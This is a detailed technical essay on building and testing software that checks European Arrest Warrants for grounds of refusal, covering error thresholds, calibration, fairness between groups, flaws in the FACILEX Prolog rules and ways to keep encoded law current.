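Comparing errors doesn't require anyone to say what a year of freedom is worth in euros. Elkan notes that costs need not be monetary and that multiplying them all by the same amount changes no decision. For a choice between flagging and staying silent, only the ratio between the costs of the two errors matters, so people need only decide how many needless checks they would accept to prevent one missed ground. This answers part of the objection, which many lawyers will raise, that liberty has no price and that it is wrong to weigh months in prison against a reviewer's hours.

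Every threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a missed ground and the harm of a false flag, so the court can't avoid choosing one. Standard learning methods aim for overall accuracy, which amounts to a threshold of 50% and treats the two errors as equally bad. Few judges would defend that ratio if someone stated it openly. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical. A software company therefore shouldn't make it alone. The court or ministry that orders the tool could set the ratio after hearing from defence lawyers, prosecutors and victims' groups, and then publish it.

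The objection is harder to answer when it concerns who gains and who loses. A miss harms the requested person while the court saves time, and rights exist partly to stop authorities from making such trades. A court that must refuse surrender can't excuse a failure to do so by saying that checking would have taken too long. However, a flag only directs the reviewer's attention, and the judge must still decide the person's case in full.

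A court could also give misses unlimited weight, which would set the threshold at zero and make the tool flag every case. This is a coherent policy, and for some grounds it may be the best one. A reviewer can compare a birth date with the age of criminal responsibility in a minute, so there is little reason to use software to select which files get that check. Searching for earlier judgments in other member states takes much longer, so a threshold above zero is harder to avoid there.

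### Whether the probabilities are right

A 5% threshold works only if the tool's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 5 of every 100 cases it rates at 5% have a ground. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), a paper on medical classifiers, says that calibration lets users adjust the threshold correctly when the relative seriousness of the errors changes. If the threshold is fixed, the tool needs to be calibrated only at that point, so a court with a firm 5% rule could focus its testing on cases near 5%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that very few studies of criminal risk scores measure calibration.

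Calibration can fail when a tool moves to a new court. Elkan proves how to adjust a probability when only the underlying frequency changes. For example, if a tool was trained on warrants of which 6% had a valid ground, and a court uses it where 12% do, a case that the tool rates at 5% should count as about 10%. Without this correction, the tool would fail to flag cases with up to twice the intended risk.

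Rule-based tools don't usually produce probabilities, but testers can measure them. If lawyers find a valid ground in 8 of 100 test files for which the tool reported "residence unclear", the probability of a valid ground given that answer is about 8%. At a ratio of 19, that is high enough to justify a flag.

Language models can make decisions that contradict their own probability estimates. Yamin and colleagues asked six small open models how likely an event was, then asked them to choose an action given the cost of each error. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Their estimates also shifted when the costs were included, although the evidence was the same. Three of the six erred in only 5–8% of decisions when told to reason step by step, and earlier studies found larger commercial models fairly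 coherent. Courts may still need small models, however, because they may have to keep case files on their own computers. A simple remedy is to leave the costs out of the model's prompt and use ordinary code to compare its probability with a threshold based on those costs.

### An invented example with 10,000 warrants

In a hypothetical example, a tool checks 10,000 warrants, of which 600 have a valid ground for refusal. It finds 95% of the grounds in ordinary files but only 75% in poorly translated ones, and it wrongly flags 5% of the warrants without a ground.

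| | Ordinary files | Poorly translated files | All files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warrants | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Valid grounds | 420 | 180 | 600 |
| Grounds found | 399 | 135 | 534 |
| Missed grounds | 21 | 45 | 66 |
| False flags | 379 | 91 | 470 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 51% | 60% | 53% |

The provider could truthfully advertise that the tool finds 89% of valid grounds, but the misses fall unevenly. People with poorly translated files make up 30% of those with a valid ground but account for 68% of the misses. The tool misses a valid ground for one in four of them, compared with one in twenty of the others.

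Overall accuracy is even less informative. The tool is right in 94.6% of cases, but a tool that never flagged anything would be right in 94%.

Nearly half the flags, 470 of 1,004, are wrong. At a ratio of 19, the flags are still well worth checking, because finding the 534 valid grounds matters far more than avoiding the wasted checks. Flags are also more often correct in the poorly translated files, because valid grounds are more common there. A court that looked only at flags would therefore conclude that the tool works best for people with poorly translated files, when it actually serves them worst.

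One remedy is to have a person check every poorly translated file that the tool didn't flag. Of these 1,774 files, 45 (about 2.5%) contain a missed ground. That is below the 5% threshold, so the cost rule alone wouldn't justify the work unless a miss were at least 39 times as bad as a needless check. A court that considers the unequal burden unjust has to weigh that injustice separately or find a cheaper remedy, such as paying for a new translation of only the passages that decide whether a ground applies.

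### Equal error rates and equal predictive value

Fairness between groups has several definitions, and two of them often conflict. Equal error rates mean the tool misses the same share of valid grounds in each group and wrongly flags the same share of people who have no valid ground. Equal predictive value means a flag is equally likely to be correct in each group. The conflict became widely known in 2016 through a dispute over COMPAS, an American risk score. The news organisation ProPublica criticised its unequal error rates, and its developer replied that the scores had equal predictive value.

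An example shows why a tool generally can't satisfy both definitions. Suppose 50 of the 100 people in group A have a valid ground, but only 10 of the 100 in group B do. The tool finds 80% of the valid grounds in each group and wrongly flags 10% of the other people, so its error rates are equal. In group A, it raises 40 correct flags and 5 false ones, so 89% of its flags are correct. In group B, it raises 8 correct flags and 9 false ones, so only 47% are correct.

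To bring group B up to 89%, the tool could raise only one false flag alongside the 8 correct ones. It would then wrongly flag about 1% of the people without a ground in group B but still 10% in group A, so the error rates would no longer be equal. In general, if b is the share of people with a valid ground, s the share of those grounds that the tool finds and f its false-flag rate, the share of correct flags is

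s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

With s and f fixed, this rises with b. So a tool that finds any grounds at all can meet both definitions only if grounds are equally common in each group or the tool never raises a false flag.

Some grounds for refusal are more common in one country's warrants than in another's. Articles 4(6) and 4a apply only when the warrant is for a sentence. In the European Commission's figures for 2023, 911 of Romania's 995 warrants were for a sentence, compared with none of Ireland's 41. Even if a tool had the same error rates for both countries' warrants, its flags would not be equally reliable.

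For a warrant tool, equal miss rates across groups should usually come first, because a missed ground does more harm than a false flag. But the court should not pursue equality alone, because the tool could reach it by getting worse at ordinary files. In the 10,000-warrant example, that would add 84 missed grounds and help nobody. Setting a maximum miss rate for every group avoids this. The court should also monitor predictive value, since reviewers who find that most flags for one group are wrong may start to ignore the correct ones too.

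### Translation, names and thin files

Poorly translated files like those in the example also occur in real cases. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, interviewed 161 professionals and 21 requested persons in 19 member states for its 2024 study. A Finnish judge told the agency that a warrant can become ambiguous in translation, and a Portuguese lawyer called the translation of procedural documents "a disaster". In 13 of the countries, interpreters commonly translated documents aloud, which leaves no translated text for a lawyer or a tool to check later.

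Small differences in wording can decide a case. Under Article 4a, it matters whether the person received a summons in person or someone merely delivered it to their address. If the translation blurs this distinction, the tool may wrongly apply an exception and miss the ground. Speakers of less common languages probably face this problem more often. An Estonian judge told FRA that sometimes even a Lithuanian interpreter can't be found, and courts in Malta may use two interpreters who work through English. These interviews are not representative and can't be used to estimate an error rate.

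Machine translation may help with the shortage, but lawyers seem too willing to trust it. *AI Literacy for Legal Translation* (2026) cites recent surveys from Greece and Canada in which legal professionals regularly used free translation software and were highly satisfied with it, and many corrected little or nothing. A 2024 survey in Poland found similar trust and little awareness of the risks.

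These surveys measure habits, but a developer also needs to know how often translation changes a legal finding. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) argues that evaluating systems in real use requires help from professional translators, institutions and the communities affected. To test a warrant tool, lawyers could enter the same cases in the original language and in translation, then count how often the reported grounds differ.

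Name matching can also cause errors. To find an earlier judgment, software has to match a person's name and birth date across several countries' records, and names from Arabic, Greek or Cyrillic script can have more than one Latin spelling, such as Youssef and Yusuf. A search that requires an exact match could miss a judgment that would prevent surrender under Article 3(2), while a looser search could attach another person's record to the file. The threshold for accepting a match, like the threshold for flags, should therefore depend on how much harm each kind of error would do. FRA's interviewees described warrants against the wrong person that authorities withdrew after a lawyer in the issuing state helped. Few requested persons have such a lawyer, so similar mistakes may go uncorrected in other cases.

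The third problem is files that contain too little evidence. According to the European Commission, Czechia reported 22 of the 36 refusals in 2023 for lack of requested information, so the problem can vary widely between countries. It probably also varies between people. An employee with a lease and payslips can easily prove residence for Article 4(6), but someone who works informally and rents a room without a contract may live in the same town for ten years and have no documents to prove it.

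Removing nationality from the tool's inputs would not solve these problems. American risk scores leave out race, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that they typically include age, which correlates with race in American criminal data. Ignoring a characteristic can also cause errors. For example, scores that ignore sex may overstate women's risk of reoffending. Testers need to know each person's language and nationality to find out whether the tool works worse for some groups than others.

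### When to answer "cannot determine"

A tool should answer "cannot determine" when a missing or unreliable fact could change its finding. A probability alone doesn't show whether such a fact is missing or unreliable. A tool may give a case a 5% probability because good evidence points against the legal ground, or because nobody recorded where the person lives and 5% is the average. In the second situation, the reviewer needs to find out where the person lives.

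Most grounds have several conditions, so the tool needs a rule for combining them. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on checking scientific claims, considers the case where wrongly accepting a claim is the worse error. Its rule accepts a claim only if every critical condition has support, and rejects it if any condition is contradicted. For warrants, the worse error is usually to report wrongly that no ground applies. The tool should therefore rule out a ground only when at least one of its conditions definitely fails. Under Article 4(4), the ground does not apply if the time limit is still running, regardless of jurisdiction. If the time limit has expired but jurisdiction is unclear, the tool should answer "cannot determine" and name jurisdiction as the missing point.

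Ordinary code can detect a blank answer in a questionnaire, but language models are less reliable at noticing missing information. Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both error costs with irrelevant text in some of their decision problems. With direct prompting, the six models correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in only 11–43% of cases. Training raised this to at least 93% for five of them, but the trained models made more mistakes on complete problems than a specialist model did. Five of the six did best when one trained model checked for missing information and another made the decision. This is indirect evidence for warrants, because the missing item was a cost rather than a fact about a person, but it supports making the completeness check a separate step.

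A result of "cannot determine" can also do harm, because it may lead to a request to the issuing state under Article 15(2), and the person may stay in custody until the state replies. The tool should list only the missing facts that could change the result, and list them all at once. Testers should also count "cannot determine" results separately for each group. In the invented example, a tool that returned "cannot determine" for all 2,000 poorly translated files would miss none of their 180 valid grounds, but it would not help the court find them.

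## Turning legal rules into checkable code

A tool can identify a missing fact only if someone has worked out which facts each ground for refusal depends on. In a rule-based system, lawyers and programmers do this when they break each legal provision into conditions.

### From the British Nationality Act to FACILEX

In 1986, in an early example of this method, Marek Sergot and colleagues published a version of the British Nationality Act as a logic program, a set of if-then statements from which a computer can draw conclusions. Legislation suits this method because much of it already states what follows when certain conditions are met.

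FACILEX uses Prolog, a programming language built for logic programs. Billi and Parenti (2025), in *Access to Justice through AI*, explain how the project encoded the grounds for refusal. Each paragraph of the Framework Decision has its own rule, labelled with the article number, so that a lawyer can compare the two. In plain words, the rules for Article 3(3), on the age of criminal responsibility, are:

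- Article 3(3) applies if the case is an EAW matter and the person is under age in the executing state.
- A person is under age in the executing state if their age is below 14.

Exceptions are separate rules that block other rules. Under Article 4a, for example, a court may refuse surrender if the person was absent from the trial, but not for that reason alone if they knew the date and knew the court could decide without them. The program reports a ground for refusal only if it can't prove that an exception applies.

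National laws have their own rules alongside the EU ones. If Article 3(3) and the matching Italian provision both apply, the user sees both, which suggests that Italy has adopted the EU ground correctly. A national rule can also supply one condition of an EU rule. In Portugal only a judge can authorise phone tapping, so if another authority approved a foreign request for it, this helps establish a ground for refusing a European Investigation Order.

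Each answer in the questionnaire sets one fact. Most questions come from the official warrant form, and the developers added others on matters such as amnesty. The program then tries to prove each ground and produces a proof tree, which lists the rules it used and the facts that satisfied them. The language model GPT-4 turns the tree into ordinary prose. The developers set its randomness to the minimum and gave it a fixed structure to follow, because its early outputs left out important facts and relied on everyday usage for the meaning of legal terms.

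### A theft on the eve of a birthday

Billi and Parenti demonstrate the system on a case inspired by a real one. Seydou was born in France on 1 January 2010 and lives in Bobigny. On the evening of 31 December 2023, he and some friends stole spirits. The French police caught him and released him to his parents, who took him to Italy to get him away from bad company. The French authorities then identified him from security camera footage and issued a European Arrest Warrant (EAW).

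Criminal responsibility starts at 14 in Italy, and Seydou was a few hours short of 14. The system correctly reports that Italy must refuse surrender under Article 3(3). One branch of the proof tree shows that this is a European Arrest Warrant case, since France wants to prosecute Seydou for theft and he is in Italy. The other shows that he is under age in Italy because he is 13.

### Errors in the printed example

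The example as printed contains several mistakes that any team could make, though the published figures may be simplified and the live platform may behave differently.

The test "below 14" does not specify the date at which age is measured. Seydou turned 14 the day after the theft, so he was almost certainly 14 when the warrant reached Italy. If a clerk enters his current age, the test fails and the software misses a mandatory ground for refusing the warrant. Italian law is more precise. The warrant bill published by the Camera dei deputati refers to a person who was under 14 when the offence took place. In other countries, the relevant date may be that of the charge, according to the European Commission. The software should therefore take the birth date and the legally relevant date, both of which the court normally has, and calculate the age.

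The general rule also fixes the age at 14, although Article 3(3) leaves the age to the executing state. Suppose Italy asks France to surrender a 13-year-old. Billi and Parenti write that no ground for refusal would apply, because the French limit is 13. Under the printed rules, however, France must refuse, because the general rule covers every executing state and 13 is below 14.

The separate French rule doesn't correct this, because it applies if the person is "under age in France", and the general definition can satisfy that condition too. Prolog accepts a conclusion if any rule proves it, so if both definitions are in the same program, the user will see an EU ground and a French ground that agree but are both wrong. In a state where responsibility starts at 16, the general rule would instead miss a 15-year-old, and only a correct national rule could catch the case. The general rule should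 look up the executing state's age limit rather than contain a number.

Finally, the proof tree treats theft as one of the offences that Article 2(2) exempts from the double criminality check. The list in the Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision of 13 June 2002 on the European arrest warrant* (2002) does not include ordinary theft. The error doesn't affect Seydou's result, because his age is enough to decide it. In another case, it would switch off the double criminality check and could lead to a missed ground for refusal under Article 4(1).

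The tree appears to treat the listing as a fact the user entered. It would be better to ask the user which category the issuing authority ticked on the form. The executing court relies on the issuing state's definition of the offence, but the European Commission advises it to ask for clarification if there is an obvious error. If France had ticked "organised or armed robbery" for a few stolen bottles, the judge should know that, but a yes-or-no answer would hide it.

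### A fluent explanation of a wrong fact

GPT-4's explanation repeats the mistake without qualification: "Theft falls under the offences listed in Article 2(2)". It also describes Seydou as 13 years old, without mentioning that the relevant age is his age on the night of the theft. Billi and Parenti call the explanation legally correct and praise it for adding no facts. It does follow the proof tree closely, but that can't correct an error in the tree, and readers will probably trust a clear paragraph more than a page of Prolog.

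The model is also instructed to add any information it has on the source of law, so it may include legal content that no lawyer has approved. It would be safer to remove that instruction and print the text of the article next to the explanation, so that the reader could check whether the article's list includes theft.

### Whether 13 is a fixed limit in France

Two French laws use 13 as an age limit in different ways. The Ministère de la Justice's *Dispositions du CJPM relatives à la présomption de non-discernement des mineurs* quotes the domestic rule, Article L.11-1 of the juvenile justice code, which presumes that children under 13 lack discernment, roughly the capacity to understand what they are doing. This presumption can be challenged. The Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du jeudi 10 décembre 2020* (2020) records one group's proposal to make it irrebuttable, and the Défenseur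 des droits (2023), France's rights ombudsman, later called for a limit of 13 without exceptions.

French warrant law, by contrast, sets a fixed age limit. Article 695-22, in a translation by French Business Law, requires refusal if the person was under 13 at the time of the acts. FACILEX therefore uses the right age for France, although the printed rule again lacks the date.

The Court of Justice ruled in *Piotrowski* (2018) that a court executing a warrant checks only whether the minor has reached the minimum age and can't add an assessment of individual circumstances. A programmer who started from the juvenile code might have wrongly added a question about the child's maturity. Whoever encodes a rule therefore has to find the provision that governs warrants, even when another law uses the same age.

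### What to do with an unanswered question

Every question in FACILEX is optional except the opening ones about the type of request and the countries involved. Billi and Parenti warn that the platform may be unable to produce a positive result if the user leaves some questions blank. Under the printed rules, Article 3(3) would be missing from the answer both when a user leaves out Seydou's age and when a user enters 30.

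Under a convention called negation as failure, a program treats anything it can't prove as false. This works for a train timetable, because a train that isn't listed doesn't run, but a case file on the day of an arrest is rarely that complete. Missing information can produce false flags, because the program treats an exception it can't prove as absent.

The remedy is to give every condition and exception one of three values: established, ruled out or unknown. These values then determine the result for each ground.

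| Result | When the tool gives it |
| --- | --- |
| Applies | Every condition is established and every exception is ruled out |
| Does not apply | At least one condition is ruled out, or at least one exception is established |
| Undetermined | In all other cases |

"Undetermined" is the "cannot determine" answer described earlier. Partial information is sometimes enough for a firm result. Suppose the file gives only Seydou's birth year, 2010. Everyone born that year was 13 on 31 December 2023, the date of the theft, so Article 3(3) applies whatever his birthday is. If the theft had happened a day later, he would have been 14 if he was born on 1 January and 13 otherwise. In that case, the tool should answer "undetermined" and ask for the exact date.

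Sometimes an omission from a document has legal consequences. Under Article 4a, the court may refuse a warrant unless it states that one of the exceptions applies. If the warrant doesn't mention how the person learned of the trial, the exception that depends on this is ruled out, although the court may still ask for more information. Someone has to read the warrant to know that this information is missing, so the questionnaire should offer separate answers for "the warrant does not mention it" and "not yet checked".

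### How to find the missing facts

*A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from Toulouse for deciding systematically what to ask, and applies it to data sharing between police forces. The framework has separate rules for whether a law covers a situation, whether the situation meets the law's conditions, and which rules override others. This lets the system distinguish a case the law doesn't cover from a covered case that lacks a required fact.

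An undecided result can be "contradictory" or "indecisive". It is contradictory if the rules lead to incompatible conclusions. The team expects this to happen mostly because of a coding error or a missing exception, so the system refers the conflict to an expert. A result is indecisive if no rule is satisfied. In that case, the system turns each relevant rule into a decision tree with one condition at each branching point and looks for the conditions that the case doesn't meet.

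A simple search stops at the first unmet condition, so a user might supply one fact and then find that the system needs another. The improved version sets aside the unmet condition and any that depend on it, then continues to the end of the rule. It can then list all the missing facts at once, as a warrant tool should.

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Support Compliance with the General Data Protection Regulation* (Kingston, 2017) recommends that a rule-based system first check the condition on which the others depend. If the warrant is for a prosecution, the tool can skip the questions about absence from the trial and about serving a sentence at home.

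The Toulouse design can return a firm answer when a fact is missing, which would be dangerous in a warrant tool. Its main example is a rule that lets police process sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, only under strict conditions. The team adds a default rule that prohibits the processing unless those conditions hold. If the user leaves one of them blank, the default rule still applies. Under the published algorithm, the system would then return "prohibited" without prompting the user for the missing fact.

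In privacy law, that mistake errs on the side of caution. Surrender law has the opposite default, because Article 1(2) requires states to execute warrants. A tool with the same design could therefore advise surrendering a person just because an answer was left blank. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues have tested their framework only in proofs of concept, so its performance on real cases is still unknown.

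### Evidence from AI Act compliance checkers

*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 public online questionnaires that help organisations work out their duties under the AI Act. It found that none checked whether the user's answers were complete and consistent before giving a legal conclusion.

The researchers also ran six invented scenarios through eight of the tools and analysed the 48 resulting reports. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge, such as a word that made the conclusion conditional or uncertain. This measure only detects wording, and some caution is appropriate when a tool lacks facts, but the reports often did not distinguish uncertainty about the facts from uncertainty in the law.

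Tao and colleagues recommend that a report include its current conclusion, the unresolved fact and how resolving that fact would change the answer. For a warrant, the report could read: "Undetermined. Article 3(3) applies if the person was under 14 on 1 January 2024. The file gives only the birth year." This is short enough for a busy judge to read, and the court can see what to request.

Tao and colleagues also found a tool that reduced a detailed legal test to one word or phrase. The tool classed any "real-time biometric identification" as prohibited, although the relevant ban covers only use by law enforcement in public places. Users with a lawful private system had to give an inaccurate answer to continue. Tao and colleagues did not establish a definitive legal answer for every output, so their study shows recurring design faults but not an overall error rate.

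### Grounds that the software can't decide alone

A tool may cover a ground without being able to decide whether it applies. For Article 4(4), FACILEX asks the user to state whether the case is out of time. Its developers judged that encoding the time limit for every offence in every country would take too long. A lawyer who doesn't know whether the limit has passed gets a reminder that the ground exists, but no help with the calculation.

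FACILEX handles double criminality in the same way. The user states whether the act is a crime in the executing state, because answering automatically would require encoding that state's criminal law. Even if that law were fully encoded, comparing the offences would be difficult. The Cour de cassation (2022) considered an Italian warrant for a ten-year sentence for "devastation and looting". The Italian offence requires a breach of public peace, but the closest French offence, theft with destruction or damage, does not.

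The Court of Justice ruled in July 2022 that the acts need only be a crime in the executing state, even if the two states define the offence differently. Where a single offence consists of several acts, only some of them need to be criminal there. A program that compared the definitions element by element would have wrongly flagged the warrant. A better design would list the acts from the warrant and have the user enter which national offence, if any, each would amount to. For a single offence, one match would be enough to rule out the ground for refusal.

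Other judgments are harder to turn into rules. FACILEX's legal experts summarised cases with a standard template, and the developers encoded a 2023 Bulgarian judgment about a woman who wanted to serve her sentence near her family. The resulting rule treats closeness to family as humane treatment, which satisfies one condition for Article 4(6). This makes one court's reason in one case decisive for later cases, even for someone who moved in with relatives last month.

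The Court of Justice requires a broader assessment under Article 4(6), including the person's family, language, culture and work, and the length and nature of their stay. A tool could display these factors and record what the judge found on each, without adding them up. Billi and Parenti acknowledge that their summaries depended on each expert's interpretation and took a lot of work. The Toulouse team leaves out case law for now, which keeps its rules clear but omits any conditions that courts have added.

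### Prison conditions and fair trials

The most serious omission from a tool based only on the listed grounds is the two-step test for fundamental rights, which the Court of Justice set out for prison conditions in *Aranyosi and Căldăraru* (2016). An executing court with evidence of poor conditions first decides whether that evidence is objective, reliable, specific and up to date, and whether it shows a real risk. The problems may affect a whole prison system or only certain prisons or groups of prisoners, so a single warning for each country would be too crude.

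The court then decides whether this particular person would face the risk. It must ask the issuing state where and how it will hold them. If the issuing judicial authority gives or endorses an assurance that the person will be treated properly, the executing court must rely on that assurance unless it has precise evidence against it. If a real risk remains, the court must postpone surrender and can't weigh the risk against the benefits of cooperation between states. If it can't rule out the risk within a reasonable time, it must decide whether to end the procedure.

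Some of this is suitable for code. The European Commission summarises the standards for personal space in a shared cell:

| Space per person | Consequence |
| --- | --- |
| Below 3 m² | Strong presumption of inhuman or degrading treatment |
| 3 to 4 m² | Possible violation if other physical conditions are also poor |
| Above 4 m² | No problem with space itself, but other conditions still matter |

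The figure includes the area under furniture but excludes the toilet and washing area. If four people share a 12 m² cell that includes a 2 m² bathroom, each has 2.5 m², so the presumption applies. A program that didn't subtract the bathroom would calculate exactly 3 m² each and wrongly conclude that the presumption doesn't apply. The state can rebut the presumption only if three conditions are met, most of which a judge has to assess: the shortfalls are short, occasional and minor; the prisoner has enough freedom of movement and activities outside the cell; and the prison's general conditions are adequate.

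*LM* (2018) applies a similar test to the right to a fair trial. The court looks for systemic problems with the independence of the issuing state's judges, then considers whether those problems would affect this person's case. A program can check that the judge has addressed both steps, but it can't determine from the country alone whether a trial will be fair.

The tool should show fundamental rights as a separate item, marked "not assessed" until the judge records a conclusion. Its summary should never be just "no ground found". If all the other checks are complete, the summary could read, "None of the 11 listed grounds applies. Prison conditions and fair trial not assessed." Without the second sentence, a reader could easily mistake the first for a complete answer.

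### Checking the rules before use

Having two teams encode the law independently would reveal most of the errors in the Seydou example. Each team should include a lawyer from the executing state and work from the legal text without seeing the other's rules. Software can then run both versions on thousands of invented cases and list every case where the results differ. Some differences will come from coding errors, and others from lawyers reading the provision differently. Agreement doesn't prove that the rules are correct, because both teams can make the same mistake, especially if they use the same commentary.

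Boundary tests examine cases just on either side of a legal limit. Four of them reveal a lot about the printed age rules.

| Case | Printed rules | Correct result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Italy executes. The person was 13 at the offence and is now 14. The user enters 14. | No ground | Applies |
| France executes. The person was 13 at the offence. The user enters 13. | Applies | Does not apply |
| France executes. The person was 12 at the offence and is now 13. The user enters 13. | Applies | Applies |
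| Italy executes. The user leaves the age blank. | No ground | Undetermined |

The printed rules pass the test in the third row only by accident, because the wrong limit of 14 compensates for the wrong age. If a programmer corrected the French limit to 13 but still used the current age, the ground would disappear. Because a correction can expose an older error that nobody had noticed, the team needs regression tests, which means keeping every test case and running them all again after each change.

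Residence rules need boundary tests too. Italian law allows refusal under Article 4(6) if the person has lived in Italy continuously for at least five years. The printed code matches this, but Billi and Parenti describe the requirement as more than five years. A test case with exactly five years would show which version the program uses. The team should also test an Italian citizen who has just moved back, because the five-year requirement applies only to foreign residents.

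Software can test some general properties without knowing the right answer to each case. For example, changing only the issuing state should not change a person's age under Italian law. Filling in a blank may change "undetermined" to "applies" or "does not apply", but it should never change "applies" to "does not apply" or the reverse. A program that treats blanks as false will often fail the second test, because a newly entered exception can remove a ground that the program had already reported.

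A lawyer should then approve each rule separately. The approval sheet should show the legal text, the coded conditions in plain language, the exceptions, the source of every number and the test results. It should also show the wording of the questions, since a correctly coded rule can still give a wrong answer if users misunderstand what to enter. One of the compliance checkers used a confusing double negative in a yes-or-no question. For the age rule, a lawyer who had to approve the words "age below 14" would have a good chance of noticing that they don't specify the date on which age is measured.

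The finished tool should also check the user's entries. It could warn that a recorded age doesn't match the birth date, or that the user has described a warrant for prosecution but entered a final sentence. The court should store the proof tree with the result because reviewers will need it. The lawyer should date the approval because the law may change.

### Rules drafted by language models

Language models could make this work much faster, but there is little evidence on how well they draft legal rules for such tools. People wrote the rules for both FACILEX and the Toulouse framework. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues plan to use language models to extract rules from legislation but report no results.

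The closest recent evidence concerns models that answer legal questions directly. Tao and colleagues tested one compliance checker on two models, using the same scenario. The checker wrongly classified the system in the scenario as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o, but correctly classified it as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, the checker changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. These are single examples, and the newer model did better, so they are weak evidence about what current models can do, but they show that a tool's legal advice can change when its provider updates the model.

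Using the model to draft rules avoids some of this instability. The model writes a rule once, a lawyer checks it, and the approved rule applies to every case until someone changes it, even if the model is later updated. Having people write the rules does not guarantee quality, since the mistakes in the Seydou example came from a system with human-written rules.

For now, a language model is probably most useful as the second encoder. A legal team could write its own rules, give the model only the legislation, and compare the two versions on the same test cases. This costs far less than a second team of experts, and a lawyer only has to resolve the differences. However, the model may have learned from published code and could repeat its errors, such as the general age limit of 14. The lawyers should also write the expected test answers themselves, because a model that wrote both the rules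 and the answers could misread a provision and still pass every test.

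## Keeping the law in the tool current

A rule that passes every test when a lawyer approves it can give wrong answers a month later if a parliament amends the law or a court reinterprets it. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) compared the provisions cited in 156,650 Thai court decisions with the law of September 2026. In 50.7% of the decisions, at least one cited provision had changed. Some of these decisions date from 1935, so a new tool would go out of date more slowly. In a question set that members of the team had based on 2024 law, 2.3% of the citations were out of date after two years. Although this share is small, a user can't tell which answers depend on the outdated citations.

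### How a tool comes to apply outdated law

The simplest reason a tool applies outdated law is that a repealed provision remains in its index, the store of texts it searches. Deleting the provision would cause other errors, because courts still apply it to events from before the repeal. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) draws on 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, some of which still apply statutes that the Civil Code replaced in 2021. The index should keep the repealed text and record its end date.

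Amendments often reach a tool late. An amending act may contain only instructions, such as replacing one number with another, and someone has to merge these into the full text. Official overviews lag too. The Council of the European Union's *Implementation of Council Framework Decision 2002/584/JHA of 13 June 2002* (2025) summarises in a table what governments have reported about their warrant laws. It lists 2004 and 2014 as the dates when Czech legislation took effect, but Czechia had adopted a further amendment by March 2025, which a team still relying on the table would miss.

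Courts sometimes change what a law requires while its wording stays the same. In June 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *A Member State that refuses to execute a European arrest warrant* (2026) announced that a state that refuses a warrant over prison conditions must enforce the sentence itself. No article of the Framework Decision changed, so software that monitored only legislation would have missed the new duty.

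A language model can also answer from memory, which ends at the cutoff date of its training data. Updating the index doesn't update this memory. *CALRK-Bench* (2026), a test of Korean legal reasoning, cites earlier research in which models often failed to adjust their judgments after a statute changed.

An AI model answering from memory can produce law that never existed. In July 2025 a US federal judge withdrew an opinion that contained fabricated quotations and cited an apparently non-existent case. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) uses the incident in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* to argue for restraint in using generative AI for legal work. A reader can catch an invented case by looking it up, but a superseded provision is harder to notice because the citation leads to a real law.

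FACILEX has little protection against outdated rules. Billi and Parenti explain that the time when a rule is in force is "never explicitly formalized", because they assume that any rule they have encoded is valid. The system handles only periods of time that are part of a rule, such as five years of residence in Italy. If Italy reduced that to three years, a programmer would presumably overwrite the number, and the tool could no longer answer a question under the old rule. Leaving out the dates when each rule is in force is a reasonable shortcut for a research project that describes the law at one moment, but a court that uses the tool every day needs them.

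### When national law breaches EU law

A tool can reproduce current national law exactly and still conflict with EU law. In April 2026 the European Commission decided to take Czechia and Hungary to the Court of Justice over their warrant laws, which both had already amended after earlier complaints, according to its *Commission decides to refer Czechia and Hungary to the Court of Justice*.

The Hungarian dispute concerns double criminality. Hungarian law requires the court to refuse surrender if an offence is outside the exempt list and is not a crime in Hungary, but the Commission says judges must have discretion. The Czech dispute partly concerns temporary transfers, in which the requested person goes to the issuing state before the decision on surrender. Czech law limits these transfers to 10 days, but under the Framework Decision the two judicial authorities decide the length.

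The tool shouldn't silently replace the Hungarian "must" with the EU's "may". In *Popławski* (2019), the Court of Justice held that a framework decision alone does not oblige a national court to set aside a conflicting national law. The court must still interpret national law in line with the framework decision as far as possible. The judge decides whether the Hungarian text leaves room for that. The tool could report that Hungarian law requires refusal, that EU law only permits it, and that the Commission referred this conflict to the Court of Justice in April 2026. A referral states the Commission's position, and the Court may disagree.

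Such conflicts are fairly common. The Commission also referred Poland and Sweden to the CJEU in June 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Sweden and Poland brought before CJEU* (2025). Including Austria, it referred at least five states in 18 months.

### Which date decides

To find the right version of a rule, a tool has to distinguish the date of the act, the date of the court's decision, and the date the tool's editors recorded the rule.

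Under Italian warrant law, the date of the act determines whether someone was under 14. The court usually follows the procedure and deadlines in force on the date of the decision, although a new law may contain transitional provisions for cases already under way. In criminal cases, the accused normally benefits if a later law reduces the penalty. The recording date has no legal effect, but it shows whether a wrong answer came from a late update or from a badly written rule.

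Each version of a rule therefore needs its own record. This example uses a German rule on blood samples, with an invented recording date.

| Field | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Jurisdiction | Germany |
| Source identifier | Code of Criminal Procedure, section 81a(2) |
| Version | 2 |
| In force from, until | 24 August 2017, no end date |
| Deciding date | Date of the police order |
| Recorded from, until | 15 September 2017, no end date |
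| Depends on | Criminal Code, section 316 (drunk driving) |
| Status | Active, suspended or disputed |
| Relevant judgments | Identifier and date of each |

Let d be the deciding date and q the date when someone asks the question. The tool should use the record for which

in force from ≤ d < in force until, and recorded from ≤ q < recorded until.

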